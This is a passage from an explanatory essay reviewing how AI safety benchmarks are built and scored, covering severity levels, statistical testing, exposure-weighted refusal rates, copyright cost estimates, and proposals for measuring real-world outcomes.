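| State which risks they leave out | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 17% |
| Distinguish levels of severity and justify them | 7% |

A benchmark of known risks tests for failures that its designers listed in advance, such as insults or familiar jailbreak prompts. Only two of the 210 benchmarks test for unforeseen failures. A fixed list can be reasonable, as it is in a vehicle inspection, but a developer misleads people by presenting a pass as evidence of general safety. About two-thirds of the benchmark papers contain no description of the risks that the list omits.

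A pass-or-fail score ignores how severe each failure is. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, but 22 of them have no principled basis for the levels. Their designers relied on their own judgement, let a language model assign the levels or gave no explanation. This matters when someone averages the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, two answers rated 3 have the same average as one rated 1 and one rated 5, but the second pair is far worse if a 5 means somebody could die.

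Yu and colleagues searched machine-learning, language-processing and ethics conferences, along with preprints, for terms such as "safety", "fairness" or "red teaming" together with "benchmark". They coded the benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped revealing new practices, at about 160, then continued to 210 to make sure. This method is good for finding what kinds of weakness exist but less reliable for estimating how common each one is, because the 210 benchmarks are neither a random sample nor the whole field.

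One researcher coded each benchmark and another checked the answers. This catches mistakes but probably hides some disagreement, because the checker had already seen the first answer. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. The review is strong evidence that pass-or-fail scoring of known risks dominates the field, but its counts are too rough to distinguish 79% from 81%.

### Definitions and statistical tests in 445 benchmarks

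Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed all kinds of language-model benchmarks, only 8.1% of which concern alignment. Their paper, *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, is a different study from the review by Rismani and colleagues, which has almost the same title. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then read those papers and kept 445.

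Of these, 78.2% define what they are meant to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions are contested, as is common for concepts like "harmlessness", so only about four in ten benchmarks have a widely agreed definition. Some 53.4% offer evidence that the benchmark measures what it should, though this is a generous count because it includes cases where the designers only argue that their questions capture what users want. Only 31.2% compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

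Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model gives 12 unsafe answers to 100 prompts and another gives 8. The second looks a third safer, but if the answers are independent, the difference of 4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8, so the second model could easily be the worse one. With 1,000 prompts and the same rates, the margin would be less than 3 points and the difference would be convincing. Readers of a paper that reports only the two rates have to do this calculation themselves.

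Two specialists who separately coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52). The figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable than the one for contested definitions, because a reader can see whether a paper reports a test. The review also leaves out company benchmarks that weren't published at one of these conferences, and those benchmarks may be better or worse.

### What benchmark developers say

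Reviews of papers can't show why these weaknesses persist. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. The developers thought benchmarks should track progress, allow comparisons between models and hold companies to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone used theirs for these purposes. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but still couldn't tell whether any company had adopted it. He had meant to keep improving it, but without feedback he had little reason to. Four of the five had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to.

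The developers in industry described testing their own products with records of real conversations, users' feedback and deliberate attacks rather than published benchmarks. They said they revised these tests as problems appeared. Benchmark scores can differ from results in deployment for a practical reason: a company can see what its users do, while an outside team that publishes a fixed list of prompts gets no such information. Publication also makes the list less useful as a test. One developer assumes that AI companies will collect any published prompt as training data, so he estimates an expiry date for each dataset.

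The developers also struggled to get people to agree on what is harmful. One, who works on mental health, held repeated training sessions and several rounds of annotation because even clinical psychiatrists disagreed. He treated disagreement as an obstacle to a valid benchmark. Another thought disagreement reflected real differences between communities and that a benchmark should record the range of opinion. Both views are reasonable, but they lead to different scores for the same answers.

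The interviews covered five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, so they can't show how common these experiences are. They also don't establish that companies' internal tests predict harm any better. Companies rarely publish those tests, so outsiders can't check.

### Correcting a score for exposure

Yu and colleagues propose a simple way to bring a score closer to actual use, which is to multiply a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

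harmful requests answered, as a share of all requests = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests that are of this kind

They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and frequencies from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. The table shows the formula applied to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

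| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Answered per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 115 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 12 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.1 |

As proportions, the first two results are 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence. An earlier version of the paper swapped them, although its inputs gave about 0.009 for sexual content and 0.0015 for violence. In the current version, the results in both categories for all 20 models follow from the refusal rates and frequencies it gives.

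Correcting for how often each kind of request occurs changes which problem looks most urgent. Haiku's refusal rate is only slightly lower for sexual requests than for violent ones, but sexual requests are so much more common that it answers almost ten times as many of them. Raising the refusal rate for sexual requests by two percentage points would prevent about as many answers as refusing every violent request.

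Yu and colleagues write that the correction preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but the ranking can change when the categories are added together. Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on average across the four categories and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 83%, so Opus looks slightly safer. But Opus was more willing to answer sexual requests, which are by far the most common. Out of 10,000 ordinary requests, Opus would answer about 200 in these four categories and Llama about 137.

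We can't conclude from this that Llama is safer, because the correction covers only exposure and the rate of hazardous outputs in the expected-harm formula, not how severe the harm is or how likely an answer is to cause any. An erotic story written for an adult probably harms nobody, while help with planning an attack could contribute to many deaths. If a violent answer does ten times as much harm on average as a sexual one, Haiku's two largest categories do about the same total harm. If it does a thousand times as much, the violent answers do about a hundred times as much total harm as the sexual ones.

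The correction also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, most of which a language model wrote. Real requests may be milder, and people who are refused may reword and try again. A refusal can also be the wrong response, for example to a teenager who mentions hurting themselves. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they want to show a pattern, not estimate a precise risk. They succeed, because sexual requests are 7.5 times as common as violent ones in their data, and moderate errors in the frequencies would not remove a gap that large.

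### Adding severity

In another example, Yu and colleagues include severity by estimating what copyright claims might cost a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users. They multiply five rounded numbers: about 3.65 million requests a year, a 1% chance that a request is a jailbreak attempt involving copyright, a 1% chance that the model complies, a 0.1% chance that complying leads to a legal payment, and a typical award of about $32,000. The result is roughly $10,000 a year.

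The benchmark supplies only one of these numbers, the chance that the model complies, and some of the others are weak. Yu and colleagues had no figure for how many jailbreak attempts involve copyright, so they used the figure for all attempts, which they note probably overstates the risk. They also used a typical award, but an expected cost depends on the average. Most awards in their data fall between about $345 and $2.9 million, and with a spread that wide the average could be more than ten times the typical award. The first choice probably makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, so the true cost could be well above or below $10,000. Still, anyone who disputes the estimate can see which number to replace, which they couldn't do with a refusal rate alone.

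They also estimated how often US teenagers get poor responses from chatbots about self-harm and suicide. For situations involving a suicide attempt, the estimated burden of such responses was about 14 times as large for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although 12.5% of each model's responses fell below the standard for a good response. Most of the difference comes from ChatGPT's reach among teenagers, which they put at about 20 times Claude's. The difference in burden is therefore relevant to a health authority deciding which company to approach first, but not to a parent choosing between the two chatbots. The estimate depends on assumptions about how often teenagers have such conversations, and it does not measure how many of them were harmed.

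### Checking scores against actual use

A company could test a benchmark more directly by comparing its scores with what happens after release. For example, it could check whether successive versions of a chatbot with better scores led to fewer confirmed complaints per million conversations. Assigning two versions to users at random would give stronger evidence.

Paying staff to review conversations and protect users' privacy would be expensive, but the main obstacle is probably that companies own the data and have little to gain. A company that advertises a safety score would not welcome evidence that the score predicts nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collect feedback from companies and pass it to benchmark developers. Developers could then learn that a test is out of date without anyone's conversations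 being released, but only if companies took part.

Outside researchers can run a more limited check by comparing a new benchmark with existing ones. Desai and colleagues' comparison of 56 benchmarks took about 1,050 hours of computing on an advanced AI chip. They have released their results, so the developer of a new benchmark only needs to run it on some of the same models. The comparison can reveal that a "bias" test mostly measures reasoning, but it can't show that the test predicts harm.

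### Stating the claim and who is affected

Stating exactly what a score supports takes much less work. Yu and colleagues recommend that researchers call their results "observed rates" rather than "probabilities", give margins of error and list the risks they did not test. They turned these recommendations into a 37-item checklist and tried it on AIR 2024, which fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and missed 15. Yet AIR 2024 is a fairly careful benchmark, whose designers drew its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies and checked its automatic judge against human ratings. The low result suggests both that the checklist is demanding and that the benchmark has gaps.

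Bean and colleagues offer their own checklist and propose that researchers print it in an appendix, with a reason for every item they skip. Many items on both lists take a few sentences, but others require new experiments or continuing work. The obstacle is that a paper claiming its method "refuses more of these 300 prompts" will draw fewer readers than one calling its method "safe". Authors may also fill in a checklist as mechanically as many of them once wrote impact statements.

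One doubtful recommendation from Yu and colleagues is to treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in actual use and add a safety margin, as engineers do. Benchmark designers often choose prompts because they are likely to cause failures, so the failure rate among ordinary requests could be much lower. A safety margin makes sense for a bridge because engineers know how the test load relates to the traffic, but for most benchmarks nobody has established how the test prompts relate to actual use.

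Researchers could also report who is harmed. Yu and colleagues describe work by Ali and colleagues in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. A benchmark that uses the majority's rating can record a response as harmless even when most members of the group the response insults find it harmful. Reporting each group's ratings separately would reveal this, but it requires many more raters. A group that makes up 5% of 400 raters has only 20 members, so a result of 50% for that group has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Researchers would have to recruit from the group deliberately and ask about characteristics such as religion or sexuality, which some people won't want to disclose. They would also have to decide how much weight to give each group's judgement.

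### Measuring whether people are better off

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, want researchers to evaluate what a system does for people, not only the quality of its output. They collected 28 cases from education, health care, software and law in which good test results did not lead to reliable benefits. One is a widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. The collection shows that such failures occur in several fields, but not how often, because Mondal and Bhardwaj set out to illustrate the gap and did not sample deployed systems at random.

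They define a system's utility as a change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Suppose a programmer completes 10 tasks a week unaided, 13 with an AI assistant and, after six months of relying on it, only 8 when working alone. The assistant's immediate utility is +3, but the lasting change in the programmer's own ability is −2. An employer might care mostly about the immediate gain and the programmer about the lasting loss. Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore want evaluators to first list the people a system affects and what each of them wants. They would then choose measures of those goals, work out how the system could affect them, and track the results over time for each group separately.

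This proposal comes closer to outcome evidence than any of the others, but it is also the most expensive. Researchers would have to follow people for months and would need a comparison group, and the company might replace the model before the study finished. A product can also be useful to its users and still harm other people. For example, a nudify service does what its customers want but harms the people in the photographs. Listing the people affected would deal with this only if the list included the people in the photographs.

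### The case for proxies

Someone can accept all these criticisms and still think safety researchers should build more benchmarks. The essay *Race to the Top: Benchmarks for AI Safety* argues that building them should be a high priority and that the field will probably produce too few by default.

The main argument for using benchmarks before release is that outcome data arrive only afterward, when people may already have been hurt. Developers have to choose which version to release before they have that data, and even a rough measure of hazards is better than none. Aircraft makers similarly bend wings in a laboratory before planes carry passengers, rather than wait for crash statistics.

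People who have no users can also work with proxies. A university team can run a published benchmark on a new model to check a company's claims, and another team can repeat the test. The cost is still falling. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that choosing each test question based on earlier answers can cut the cost of reproducing full rankings of models by at least 80%, in agreement with an earlier study. If journals and conferences accepted only evidence from deployed products, they would leave safety research largely to the companies that own the products and have the greatest interest in a favourable result.

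A method also doesn't have to be deployed to be worth knowing about. An experiment in concept erasure can show how a model stores what it has learned, and a failed attempt can save other researchers from repeating it. A technique that works only on a small, old model may lead to one that works on a new model. The eventual benefit may come from dozens of papers together, so it is unreasonable to expect researchers to say how much harm each one prevented.

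The argument is strongest for rare disasters. If researchers had to count biological attacks before they could study safeguards against them, they would have no useful data until an attack happened. If they valued only measured outcomes, they would also shift their work from the harms that could kill the most people to harms that are common and well recorded.

Finally, a bad score often needs little validation. If a tester gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon, the tester has found a hazard, even if the prompt was unusual. Desai and colleagues want to improve safety evaluation, and for reasons like these they worry that people will use their findings to argue against it.

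### Criticisms that survive the defence

These arguments show that not every safety paper has to demonstrate a reduction in harm, and that a score can have value before anyone has compared it with outcomes. They don't justify using a detector count or a refusal rate to claim that a method makes people safer. A researcher can get all the benefits of a proxy, including speed and low cost, and still describe the result accurately.

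The low cost of benchmarks is also an argument against some of the practices the reviews describe, because researchers can usually afford to calculate a margin of error, use a second scorer and run a few hundred human checks. Even a team that has no means of finding out what happened to a chatbot's users can test whether a 4-point difference is larger than chance would produce. Benchmarks are also defended as repeatable, but others can repeat a test only if researchers record the exact model, judge and instructions.

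The argument from rarity applies only to rare harms. For common harms, a proxy should be a first step. A company that has both the scores and the records has no good reason not to compare them, though an academic team without access to the records has a much better excuse.

Researchers have to rely on proxies for disasters that have never happened, and they can't correct those proxies against real cases. A good score therefore deserves less confidence than the same score for a common harm. Researchers can still test some of the steps that could lead to a disaster, as in the laboratory trial that compared novices with and without language models.
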